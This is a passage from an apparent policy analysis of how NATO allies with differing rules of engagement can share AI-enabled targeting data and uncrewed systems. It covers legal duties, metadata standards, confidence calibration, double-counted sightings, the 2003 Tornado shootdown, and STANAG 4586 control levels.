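The agreement did not extend beyond the alliance's border. Associated Press' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026) reported that three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in southeast Poland on 20 November, and that Poland asked its allies to consider shooting such missiles down over Ukraine. Foreign ministers discussed the request on 2 December but did not agree. Finland was open to the idea and Germany was reluctant, according to AsiaOne's *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026). The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that any country had the right to defend itself, including in Ukrainian airspace, but would presumably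 have to coordinate with Ukraine. For now, individual nations mostly decide how to respond.

NATO had sent a surveillance plane to help Poland after the missiles fell. If Poland used the plane's data to hit a missile over Ukraine, allies that oppose such interceptions would have helped with one. They would need to decide beforehand whether Poland may use the data this way, because a cruise missile crosses the border within minutes.

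### Legal duties that stay national

Even a unanimous Council cannot take over a state's own legal duties. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. An ally may use another's test results in its review but must reach its own legal conclusion, partly because the two may have signed different treaties.

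States need not publish their reviews, and the protocol gives no instructions for reviewing systems used in combination. Ally A will have reviewed its armed drone. Ally B may never have reviewed its ranking software because it doesn't consider a program that only makes recommendations to be a weapon, and Ally C is unlikely to have reviewed its radar. But Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare", and a drone that takes its targets from another country's software is arguably a new method. An assessor should ask whether each review covered the item as the allies will use it in this combination, and whether a new source of data would trigger another review.

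States can also share responsibility for what their partners do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rule in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state is responsible for helping another commit an unlawful act if the helping state knew the circumstances and would itself have broken the law by committing the act. Lawyers still argue about how much the helper must know and whether it must intend to help.

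Suppose Ally A's drone hits the medical helicopter because Ally C's radar labelled it hostile. A reasonable and honest mistake may not break the law of armed conflict. But the radar's error rate is legal evidence. If both allies knew that the radar often mislabelled helicopters and carried on without further checks, Ally A would struggle to call the strike a reasonable mistake, and Ally C would struggle to deny any part in it.

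Article 16 does not cover a lawful strike that only the helper's own policy forbids. An ally with stricter rules than the law requires could contribute to such a strike without breaking international law, and would have to answer for it at home. The Cove similarly argues that Australian commanders who use AI-derived target recommendations answer to Australian law and the Australian people, whatever targeting standard a coalition partner follows.

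### A precedent from cluster munitions

Allies have fought together under unequal obligations before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, bans most weapons that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Britain, France, Germany and Canada have joined it, but the United States, Poland and Turkey have not. Members may not help "anyone" do what the treaty forbids its members to do, even if the other state is free to do it, which makes the treaty stricter than Article 16. On its own, this ban on assistance could have made it risky for a British officer to serve in an American-led headquarters.

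Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapons themselves, and they may not "expressly request" them where the choice of munition is within their "exclusive control". They must also tell non-member governments about their obligations and make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

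The compromise has allowed members and non-members to go on operating together, but it is vague about any involvement that goes beyond being present and stops short of firing the weapon. Members disagree about whether their troops may refuel the aircraft that carry out a strike or pass on target coordinates. British law gives people in such operations a defence against prosecution, while other members think the ban on assistance still applies in full. Software adds to the uncertainty. If a British officer asks for a strike on a column of vehicles and an ally's program selects a cluster munition, nobody has expressly requested one.

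Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is useful for AI because it lists specific acts. A person can more easily check whether they may request something than whether an operation is compatible with their country's values. Allies could write similar lists for autonomous functions, stating whether their troops may supply tracks, relay orders or approve a group of targets for a partner with looser rules. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for cluster munitions, because an inspector can find a munition in a depot, but permission to attack without approval may be one setting in a program. The lists would also need updating when a country's obligations change. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, so a list of its obligations written for an exercise in 2024 would have been out of date a year later.

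### Oktenli's proposal

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. The argument starts from NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, which include accountability and governability. Two allies can follow these principles and still have different thresholds for an attack. When their systems share a network, software may act before anyone notices the difference. The more cautious ally could learn afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade.

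It would also be unclear who was responsible. Nobody designates a responsible party in advance, and Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold.

One objection is that a coalition's commander can decide which rules apply. Oktenli replies that autonomous systems are there to act faster than a commander can, and that NATO's targeting procedure, with its phases and decision points, is too slow for them. This is a good reply if the commander must decide during the attack, but it is weaker if the commander has set limits in advance, as van Diggelen and colleagues recommend, because the decision has then already been made. However, the commander still needs to know which ally's rules to base those limits on.

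Oktenli's argument assumes that NATO has connected its machines more successfully than it has, and some of the evidence on authority is dated. The article cites a 2021 German coalition agreement that rejects weapons operating entirely without human control, but that government left office in 2025. The article reports no cases of the problem and describes it as foreseeable, "not yet a live crisis". The dispute over interceptions above Ukraine suggests the problem is closer than that, although the weapons involved need not be autonomous.

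To reconcile their rules of engagement, each state would declare its threshold in a form that software can read before the allies field a shared system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. The allies would also practice handling disagreements in their exercises.

Much of the groundwork for the declarations exists. Cole, Drew and colleagues, military lawyers and officers from four countries, met at Sanremo and wrote a rules of engagement handbook that any nation can use. It lists numbered model rules with blanks for details such as location or type of target, and software could read a completed list fairly easily. Governments would have to fill it in honestly, though, and CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that NATO has no way to enforce AI standards.

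Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Oktenli suggested in July that allies publish their "authority profiles", including when a system must refer a decision to a person and how someone can stop it (*Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, Global Security Review, 2026). Oktenli also warns that opponents study the differences between allies and can design provocations that one ally's systems would respond to and another's would not. Publishing the profiles would reveal those differences. Oktenli argues that clear and compatible rules deter better than obscure ones, which may be true once the rules are compatible. Until then, allies would do better to exchange the profiles in secret.

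### The strictest rule at the airfield

The three allies in Oktenli's own example have rules that fit the airfield well. Ally A requires an officer to approve each attack. Ally B lets its weapons attack inside an agreed area once a commander has opened that area. Ally C treats incoming drones as an attack already under way, so its troops may respond in self-defence without further permission. For this test, suppose Ally B and Ally C have each added a gun that can shoot down drones, and Ally B's software directs all the weapons.

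Ally A has the strictest rule on approval, which requires that its officer have at least 20 seconds for each target. As before, the drones fly at 50 metres per second, and processing and interception take 40 seconds in all. One officer handles all six drones.

| First detection | Time for decisions | Drones the officer can check | Drones left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 260 s | 6 | 0 |
| 8 km | 120 s | 6 | 0 |
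| 6 km | 80 s | 4 | 2 |
| 3 km | 20 s | 1 | 5 |

At 8 kilometres or more, the strictest rule puts the defenders at very little disadvantage. Every ally can accept the result, and the officer has some chance of noticing the helicopter. The rule would also work well against a drone that is only taking photographs, since letting the drone go would not kill anyone.

The rule fails for this attack below 8 kilometres. At 3 kilometres it would stop two working guns from firing and leave five drones unopposed. A strict default makes sense when attacking a distant target, where holding fire is the safe choice, but not when defending people on a runway. It would also conflict with NATO's doctrine, under which rules of engagement do not limit self-defence. The allies could make an exception for self-defence, but Ally C counts firing on any incoming drone as self-defence, so its gun, the weapon most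 likely to fire, would always be exempt from the strictest rule.

A better exception would depend on time. The allies could apply Ally A's rule while the officer has at least 20 seconds for each remaining target. After that, each gun would return to its own nation's rule, while Ally A's drone would still wait for approval. A named commander would authorise this arrangement before the shift and would have to keep the helicopter away from the guns' sector, because the fallback removes the check most likely to save it. Ally A might still object, but it could do so before any aircraft was lost.

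"Strictest" is also harder to define than it looks, because rules differ in several ways at once. Suppose Ally A forbids attacks closer than 3 kilometres, to keep wreckage off a nearby town, and Ally C considers an attack imminent only within 2 kilometres. Software that applied the strictest limit in every respect would permit only what all three allies permit:

*permitted attacks = A's permitted attacks ∩ B's permitted attacks ∩ C's permitted attacks*

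The sign ∩ means "and also in", and here the result is empty. Each ally would allow some attacks, but no distance is acceptable to all of them, so the shared system would never fire. The software can detect this conflict before anyone deploys, which is a strong reason to make the declarations machine-readable even if the allies reject the strictest rule as a default.

### When a cautious ally supplies the data

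Suppose the allies apply each nation's rule only to its own weapons. Ally A's drone is in the air, waiting for approval, and its camera shows that a blurred radar track is an attack drone. Ally B's software adds this identification to the track, and Ally B's gun fires inside the agreed area without anyone's approval. Ally A has kept to its rule, but its camera has guided a strike that the rule would have barred its own drone from making.

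If the strike was lawful, Ally A has probably broken no international law, but it may still have broken a promise to its parliament. Ally A could withhold the camera data, but Ally B's gun would then fire on the radar track alone and be more likely to hit the helicopter. A strict policy on sharing data can therefore make a partner's attacks less careful.

Ally A would do better to separate information that supports an attack from information that would prevent one. It could always share "this is a helicopter", but share "this is a hostile drone" on the condition that a partner uses it only after an officer has approved the attack. The condition has to stay attached when Ally B's software merges the camera image with the radar track, or Ally B's gun will treat the merged track like any other. But the condition may then restrict a track that Ally B could have acted on without Ally A's help,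 so Ally B will want a copy of the track without the camera data.

The log would at least show which of these things happened. It should record whose data contributed to the track, as well as the threshold Oktenli wants recorded. But the log alone cannot settle who was responsible. An ally could read that the system applied Ally B's rule at 14:03 and still dispute whether that rule should have applied.

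Rehearsal is the easiest part of the remedy to start with, because allies already train together in suitable groups. Chomsky reports in *NATO Allied Air Command leads counter-drone training over Baltics* that on 27 May 2026 Romanian and Portuguese F-16s, Lithuanian air-defence units, a Spanish missile battery and a Romanian Patriot system practised against drones over Lithuania and Latvia. In such an exercise, a controller could give two units conflicting permissions for the same target and time how long they took to notice the conflict. Spain's reported rule about visual confirmation would make a good test case, because it concerns what a pilot sees and a missile battery has no pilot.

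A rehearsal would also expose conflicts within one ally's rules. Ally A's approvals last two minutes, and its drone may attack only within 5 kilometres of the airfield. If its officer starts checking as soon as the tracks appear at 15 kilometres, the first two approvals will expire before their targets come within 5 kilometres. The officer would have to wait 40 seconds before starting, which few people would guess from reading the declaration.

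### What software can check

Software can enforce the parts of a rule that depend only on a number, a time or a recorded action, but someone has to interpret the situation to apply the rest.

| Part of the rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the reported position is inside it | Whether the area is still suitable |
| Duration | Whether the approval has expired | Whether something important has changed since |
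| Approval | Who gave it, and after how many seconds | Whether the target really deserves approval |
| Visual confirmation | Whether an image was on the screen | What the image shows |
| Type of target | Whether the track has the right label | Whether to believe the label |
| Imminent attack | Speed, heading and distance | Whether they amount to an attack |
| Proportionality | How many known buildings lie below | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain |

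Many of the caveats in Afghanistan would have been easy to program because they concerned places. The rules that matter most over an airfield are in the lower half of the table, and they require judgement. Software can help with these rules too, for instance by warning that a supposed attack drone is following the helicopter's planned route. But it should not reduce a judgement to ticking a box, because people under pressure will tick the box without making the judgement.

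An air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, shows the danger. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel ordered two American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. To get the jets, the German side had reported troops in contact with the enemy, although no German troops were near the tankers. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German federal prosecutors investigated the colonel and closed the case in 2010. A program that checked the request against the rules would have found the required entry, "troops in contact", and approved the request.

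At the airfield, the most important entry is the word "hostile" on a track. Ally C's radar may apply it to anything that fails to identify itself, while Ally A's rules may reserve it for something that has shown an intention to attack. The software would find that the two words matched and allow an attack on the track.

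## Making shared data mean the same thing to every system

One ally's software can safely act on another's data only if it can read the message, both countries use its terms the same way, and the receiver knows how far to trust it. The label "hostile" on Ally C's track meets only the first condition, because Ally C and Ally A use the word differently and nobody at the airfield knows the radar's error rate.

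A common definition might not settle the matter. NATO's standard definition of "hostile" rests on an object's characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality. Any one of these is enough, so Ally C can point to a characteristic (the aircraft doesn't identify itself) and Ally A to behaviour (the aircraft is attacking), and both can say they follow NATO. Under the definition, the label alone doesn't give anyone permission to fire, but this only helps if Ally B's software treats it that way. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. Software needs something more exact than a vocabulary, so Ally C would have to state the test its radar applies, such as how many unanswered queries, at what speed and height, turn an unknown object into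 a hostile one.

### What Link 16 carries and what it leaves out

Much of the air picture that allies share travels over Link 16, a secure radio network that connects aircraft, ships and air-defence units. STANAG 5516 defines the format of its messages. A track message gives an object's number, position, course and speed, and one of seven identities that include "friend", "unknown", "suspect" and "hostile". It also carries a track-quality score, which describes how accurately the sender knows the object's position, so even a track with the top score can have the wrong identity.

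Each Patriot battery or frigate on Link 16 turns its radar echoes, called plots, into confirmed tracks and shares only the tracks, because raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, according to ECFR. The radio channel also limits what they can share. A standard Link 16 network carries roughly 100 kilobits per second, far less than an ordinary mobile phone connection.

The drawback is that each system discards echoes it cannot confidently identify, even when another ally's sensor could have confirmed them. Suppose a small drone returns a faint echo to three radars, and clutter produces an echo that faint at any given spot 20% of the time. It would be reasonable to ignore the echo on any one radar. But if clutter affects the radars independently, all three will show a false echo in the same place only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so it would be worth checking again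 if one system received all three echoes. The calculation fails if the three radars are detecting the same flock of birds, because then their errors are not independent.

Modern command-and-control systems such as Ukraine's Delta can process raw data in bulk, which recovers some of what Link 16 loses but can also weaken human control. An officer can ask Ally C's radar crew about a track their radar produced. But if software combines faint echoes from three countries' radars into one target, no crew can confirm it from its own screen, and the officer has to rely on the software. Allies may also hesitate to share raw returns because these reveal how well a radar performs.

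Sharing tracks with better information about them is a reasonable compromise for now. Some newer standards, such as SAPIENT for counter-drone sensors, already let a sensor send a confidence level with each detection.

### Labels that travel with the data

NATO has three agreements on metadata, the information attached to data to describe it:

- STANAG 5636 covers core metadata, a common set of descriptive fields such as title, creator and date.
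- STANAG 4774 covers the confidentiality label. It fixes how to write the security policy that applies, the classification level, and categories such as the countries that may receive the information.
- STANAG 4778 covers the binding between a label and its data. The binding can include a digital signature, which allows a recipient to detect whether someone has altered the data or moved the label to something else.

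Together they let software make routine decisions about release. When Ally A's camera image reaches the gateway between its network and Ally B's, the gateway checks the signature, reads the label and passes the image on if Ally B is on the list. Without a label the gateway can read, a person has to decide, and the first drone may arrive before that person has decided.

None of the three agreements defines what "hostile" means on a track. The closest thing to a shared dictionary is the information model of the Multilateral Interoperability Programme, a group of nations that started outside NATO's formal structure. The model defines military concepts and the relations between them so that command-and-control systems can exchange information. But a nation can map its own "hostile" onto the shared term without changing the test its radar applies.

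Security labels also have a side effect when software merges data. Suppose Ally A releases its camera image to all three allies, but Ally C releases its radar track only to Ally B. The merged track contains both, so only countries on both lists may see it:

*{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C} = {B, C}*

Ally A has contributed to a track that it is not allowed to see, and its officer is the only person who can recall the drone. Ally C could avoid this by also releasing a reduced version of the track that gives the position and identity but omits anything revealing the radar's performance. Intelligence services have long done something similar with written reports. For a radar that updates every few seconds, somebody has to set up the reduced version in advance.

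Ally A also wants partners to use "this is a hostile drone" only after an officer has approved the attack. A confidentiality label can't ensure this because it governs only who may have the information. Ally A could define a special category for this condition, but Ally B's weapons software would have to recognise the category and enforce the condition.

The secrecy rules behind the labels are still largely national. Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, who oversees intelligence policy at NATO, counts "32 national classification systems" that shared intelligence must pass through. NATO's own policy requires the originator's consent before anyone lowers the classification of information or releases it more widely. Partners outside the alliance usually need a security arrangement before information can be released to them. Moldova concluded one on 19 November 2026, according to NATO (2026).

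Even a single country can struggle to mark information correctly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo attributing "dysfunction" in the department to outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. The Pentagon has responded with a pilot programme in which AI helps manage the process. This could shorten delays for allies too, but the label would become another AI output that can be wrong. If the software marks the medical helicopter's flight plan as national-only, the plan will never reach Ally B's console, and nobody there will know it is missing.

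### When allied AI products disagree

Lynch gave his own example of the problem at a May 2026 conference on geospatial intelligence, which uses satellite images, maps and similar data to find things and spot changes. Breaking Defense reported the speech in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*. In his example, two allies each have an AI model trained on their own images, with their own labelling conventions and priorities. Each ally sends a report to the same NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. The commander then has to decide which report to use and how confident to be in it.

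Suppose one country's model detects twelve missile launchers beside a depot and an ally's model detects none. The first country's labellers may have counted any truck with a long tube as a launcher in the training images, while the second country's counted only launchers loaded with missiles. Both results would then describe the same trucks, and an analyst with the two labelling guides could quickly reconcile them. Or the second model may have been trained without images of snow-covered ground, in which case its result is weak evidence that no launchers are there. The commander can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the two maps.

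Lynch therefore wants allies to document whose model produced a report, what data the model was trained on and what assumptions were made, and to agree how much confidence is needed to act in each context. Lynch also asked for common metadata, common documentation for AI models and common interfaces, so that engineers needn't build a new connection for every source. Lynch said the next three years would determine whether NATO applies the rigour of its older data standards to AI before or after the technology outpaces its frameworks.

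This list is sensible, but documentation more often helps explain why two models disagree than settle which is right. If the models disagree even though both are well documented and suited to the terrain, the commander needs another look at the depot. The documents are most useful before a disagreement arises, when a headquarters can decide which model to prefer in snow.

Commercial images complicate matters further. Wentling (2026) reported in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* that the 32 allies share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. On 17 November 2026, NATO and the US Space Force announced a Global Data Marketplace meant to speed up the purchase of commercial space data (NATO, 2026). A proper route for buying data may replace some of the workarounds, but buyers still have to ask which model processed an image before they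 received it.

Two systems can also disagree when their data are identical. *One more challenge to EU unity?*, a paper from Finabel, a European centre for army interoperability, says that many military decision-support systems use fixed decision rules instead of statistical weights. It finds that current interoperability frameworks cover connections and data protection but overlook whether the systems reach the same decisions. At the airfield, one ally's software might rank the nearest drone first and another's the fastest. If each directs its own gun, both guns could fire at one drone and leave another alone. Fixed rules are easy to write down, so allies can compare them before connecting their systems. Trained models have no such written rules, so allies would have to compare the models' answers on the same test cases.

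### What "90% hostile" means

A confidence figure can mislead even when the software that produces it works correctly. Suppose Ally C's radar labels a track "90% hostile". When Ally C tested the radar on a range, nine out of ten objects scored at 90% were hostile drones, so engineers would call the score well calibrated.

But half of all the objects on the test range were hostile drones. At the airfield, most slow, low-flying objects are harmless, and only one in ten is hostile. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

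*odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely a hostile object is to produce this radar pattern than a harmless one. On the test range, the odds that an object was hostile were 1 to 1 before the radar reading, and the radar's 90% figure put them at 9 to 1 afterwards, so the evidence has a strength of nine. At the airfield, the odds before the reading are 1 to 9. Multiplying by nine gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

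When the officer reads "90% hostile", there is therefore an even chance that the object is harmless. Ally C's engineers made no mistake, and Ally B's software displayed what it received. To prevent the error, Ally C has to send either the strength of its evidence or the share of hostile objects it assumed when calculating the figure. Ally B can then recalculate the probability using the share that fits the airfield, although on the first day of a war it will largely have to guess that share.

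### One sighting counted twice

Suppose Ally B corrects the figure to 50% and sets its software to recommend an attack at 80%. The software correctly makes no recommendation. But Ally C's radar has also sent the sighting to Ally A, whose control station gives it a new track number and forwards it to Ally B. Ally B's software treats the forwarded sighting as a second report, from a different country, of a hostile object in the same place. It multiplies the odds by nine again, which brings them to 9 to 1, and recommends an attack with 90% confidence.

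Of 100 slow, low-flying objects near the airfield, 10 are hostile and 90 are harmless. The radar pattern appears for 9 of the 10 hostile objects (90%) and 9 of the 90 harmless ones (10%), so half of the 18 objects that show it are hostile. If Ally A had checked those 18 with its own camera, and the camera had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, it would have flagged about 8 of the 9 hostile objects and only about 1 of the 9 harmless ones. An object flagged by both sensors would then have about a 90% chance of being hostile. A forwarded copy of the radar result adds no new evidence, so the chance stays at 50% for all 18 objects, and one of the nine harmless ones could be the medical helicopter.

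Tracking engineers call this repeated counting of the same sighting "data incest". The error grows quickly if the copy keeps circulating, and a third count would bring the figure to 99%. It is also persuasive, because an officer who sees two allies agree seems to have good reason to stop doubting.

A source record prevents the error by giving each original observation an identifier that stays with it through every relay and merger. Ally B's software lists the observations behind each track and updates the odds only when it receives an observation that is not already on the list. In the table, C-4417 is the radar sighting and A-0932 is a later sighting by Ally A's camera, also with a strength of nine.

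| Report that reaches Ally B | Original observation | Result without source records | Result with source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally C's radar | C-4417 | 50% | 50% |
| Ally A forwards the radar sighting | C-4417 | 90% | 50% |
| Ally A's camera | A-0932 | 99% | 90% |

With source records, the software recommends an attack only after the camera has provided new evidence, rather than a step too early, when the only evidence comes from one radar.

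If Ally A merges the radar sighting with its camera image and sends a single figure of 90%, Ally B needs more than the identifiers. It could tell from them that it had already counted C-4417, but it couldn't subtract that sighting's share without knowing how much each observation contributed. Ally A therefore has to send each contribution with the merged track, which makes messages longer and is awkward on a network with as little bandwidth as Link 16.

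Link 16 procedures reduce duplicate reports by making one unit, normally the one with the best data, responsible for reporting each object. This works while all units share one network and recognise when they are tracking the same object. It is less dependable when a report leaves through a gateway, travels over a national network and comes back under a new track number.

Allies may object that source records reveal which sensors they have and where. A random identifier would hide that and still let software detect copies. But it would also hide from Ally B whether two reports came from the same recognition software. If Ally A and Ally C have bought the same software, both may mistake the same helicopter for a drone, and two separate observations will contain the same error. To help Ally B detect this, the record needs at least a code for the software and its version, which is another reason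 to ask Lynch's question about whose model produced a report.

When a report arrives with no source record, the cautious course is to treat it as a possible copy. Ally B's software would keep the stronger of the two reports and leave the figure at 50%. But it would also ignore a real confirmation from an older system, so the officer might hold fire on a drone that two sensors had correctly identified. Someone has to decide in advance whether to risk counting a copy as confirmation or ignoring a real one, and the choice may differ for a distant target and for a drone approaching the runway.

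### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a mistaken label led American forces to fire a Patriot missile at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

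The Tornado had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet when a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. The crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, queried its identity and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

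The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an identification reply. Its criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The symbol meant roughly that the object was flying like one of the world's anti-radiation missiles, but the crew had to treat it as a warning that one was attacking them.

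Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query automatically. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start, and it worked, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. An encrypted reply would have prevented the misclassification. The less reliable friendly transponders are, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence of a missile, so a computer that uses it as evidence needs a realistic figure for how often transponders fail.

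The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider air picture, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without direct links to headquarters; the crew still made the decision to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

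US Central Command focused on a different part of the events. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only about the transponder might repair the aircraft and leave the Patriot's criteria unchanged.

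The inquiry named eight contributory factors. They can be sorted by whether better shared data would have dealt with them.

| Contributory factor | Type of fault | Would better shared data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad missile criteria | Meaning of a label | Yes, if someone had compared the criteria with coalition flight profiles |
| No codes for unencrypted IFF | Missing data | Yes, if the codes had reached the battery |
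| Battery cut off from headquarters | Connection | Only with a working link |
| Tornado's IFF not replying | Equipment | No |
| Crew trained to fire early and trust the system | Training | Perhaps, if the screen had shown doubt |
| Rules that allowed fire on a misidentified aircraft | Rules of engagement | No |
| Flight routes that ignored the Patriot's position | Planning | Yes, if planners had used the battery's position |
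| Misleading instructions for flying without IFF | Procedures | No |

A common message format would not have fixed any of these problems on its own. The battery had a format for IFF codes but not the codes themselves. Several of the remedies were simple and had little to do with data standards. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew about every type of IFF failure. At the airfield, the same check would show whether the medical helicopter could answer Ally C's radar before anyone relied on the lack of a reply.

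### The losses of 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at the start of March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait, which is not a NATO member, acknowledged the incident.

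The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses but gives no reason. Unconfirmed press reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and it remained unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot would not have identified the F-15Es. The case shows that partners still shoot down each other's aircraft, but because the cause has not been established, it cannot yet support any claim about faulty data, let alone AI.

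Friendly fire also happens within one country's forces. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft fired on it, and that the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. So an investigator shouldn't assume that differences between allies' systems caused a shootdown between them.

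A replay can help separate the causes. If the allies have recorded every message as sent and as received, and what the officer saw and when, investigators can rerun the events and correct one fault at a time. They might replace the radar's "hostile" with "unknown", remove a duplicate sighting or restore a blocked flight plan, and see whether the software still recommends an attack. If the recommendation stays the same after every correction to the data, the fault probably lies in the software's rules. If it changes, investigators still have to ask why nobody caught the mistake in time, and whether an officer who noticed it could have called off a drone already in the air.

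## Handing over and stopping another ally's uncrewed system

To call off a drone in flight, an officer needs a control station that the drone accepts commands from. At the airfield, only Ally A has one. If that station fails, Ally B can't help unless its own station can take over Ally A's drone. NATO's standard for this is STANAG 4586, which covers the connections between uncrewed aircraft, the stations that control them and the command systems those stations report to.

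### The control station and its translator

The standard lets allies keep their own aircraft and stations and standardises the connections between them. In NATO's draft of the third edition, the central part is the core control system, the software an operator uses to plan a mission, fly the aircraft and operate its sensors or weapons. The software exchanges commands and reports with the aircraft through a data link interface, and tasks and results with headquarters through a command and control interface.

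A vehicle-specific module translates between the standard messages and the aircraft's own format. The aircraft's manufacturer would generally supply it, and it can run on the ground or in the aircraft. If an operator at Ally B's station sends Ally A's drone to a point north of the runway, the module turns that order into commands for the drone's autopilot.

The module means Ally B doesn't have to rewrite its station for every foreign drone, but engineers may still have to install and validate each new aircraft's module in every existing station. Five types of drone and four types of station make 20 combinations to validate, and a sixth drone adds four more. The allies avoid this work only if the new aircraft can process the standard messages directly and both sides have compatible data links.

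Some aircraft functions have no standard message. For these, the station must offer a "remote display", which shows the aircraft's own controls and readings on the foreign operator's screen. The operator can then access the function, perhaps without having trained on it. The draft also does not require compliant stations to have identical displays.

### Five levels of control

The third edition defines five levels of interoperability, which describe what one ally can do with another's aircraft. These levels are separate from the 0 to 3 scale that NATO uses for whole forces.

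| Level | What it covers | What Ally B could do with Ally A's drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receiving sensor data indirectly | See the camera image after Ally A forwards it |
| 2 | Receiving sensor data directly from the aircraft | Pick up the image with its own antenna |
| 3 | Controlling and monitoring the payload | Point the camera, or operate the weapon |
| 4 | Controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except launch and recovery | Steer the drone in flight |
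| 5 | Controlling and monitoring launch and recovery | Launch and land the drone |

Payloads include weapons, so an ally with level 3 might be able to fire the weapon of a drone that it cannot steer. The levels are independent of one another, so a higher number does not mean more power over the use of force. Ally B could fly the drone at level 4 while Ally A kept control of the weapon, which would suit Ally A's rule that its own officer must approve each attack.

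Two stations at the same level may differ in what they can do with a foreign system. A nation can limit levels 3 to 5 to control only or to monitoring only. Levels 2 and 3 apply only to the payloads a system supports, so a station that can operate a foreign camera may be unable to operate a foreign radar.

From level 2 upwards, the radio terminals on the ground and in the aircraft must also be compatible. For encryption, the draft refers users to work by other NATO groups. Ally B could therefore have the right messages and module but no encryption keys, as the Patriot battery in 2003 lacked its codes.

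### The current edition and a standard for the sea

The third edition of NATO's *STANAG 4586* is dated November 2012, and NATO issued the fourth on 5 April 2017. A Ukrainian Ministry of Defence catalogue with entries up to February 2026 still lists the fourth as current. The catalogue also lists separate agreements on a command radio link for uncrewed systems (STANAG 4660) and on fitting weapons to uncrewed aircraft (STANAG 4737). An ally that claims to comply with STANAG 4586 may have adopted neither. Lee (2026) argues in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* that AI is speeding up change in drones and making it more important for allies' systems to work together, but the fourth edition predates most of that change.

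The closest thing to a successor is STANAG 4817, which began as a standard for high-level command of uncrewed vessels. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025), it now also covers the tasks that controllers give individual vehicles and the reports the vehicles send back, and NATO intends it to support uncrewed systems in all domains. In October 2025 it was in the final stages of development and had not been ratified. The Ukrainian catalogue did not yet include it, so in early 2026 an assessor could not treat it as agreed among the allies.

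### What allies have achieved with the standard

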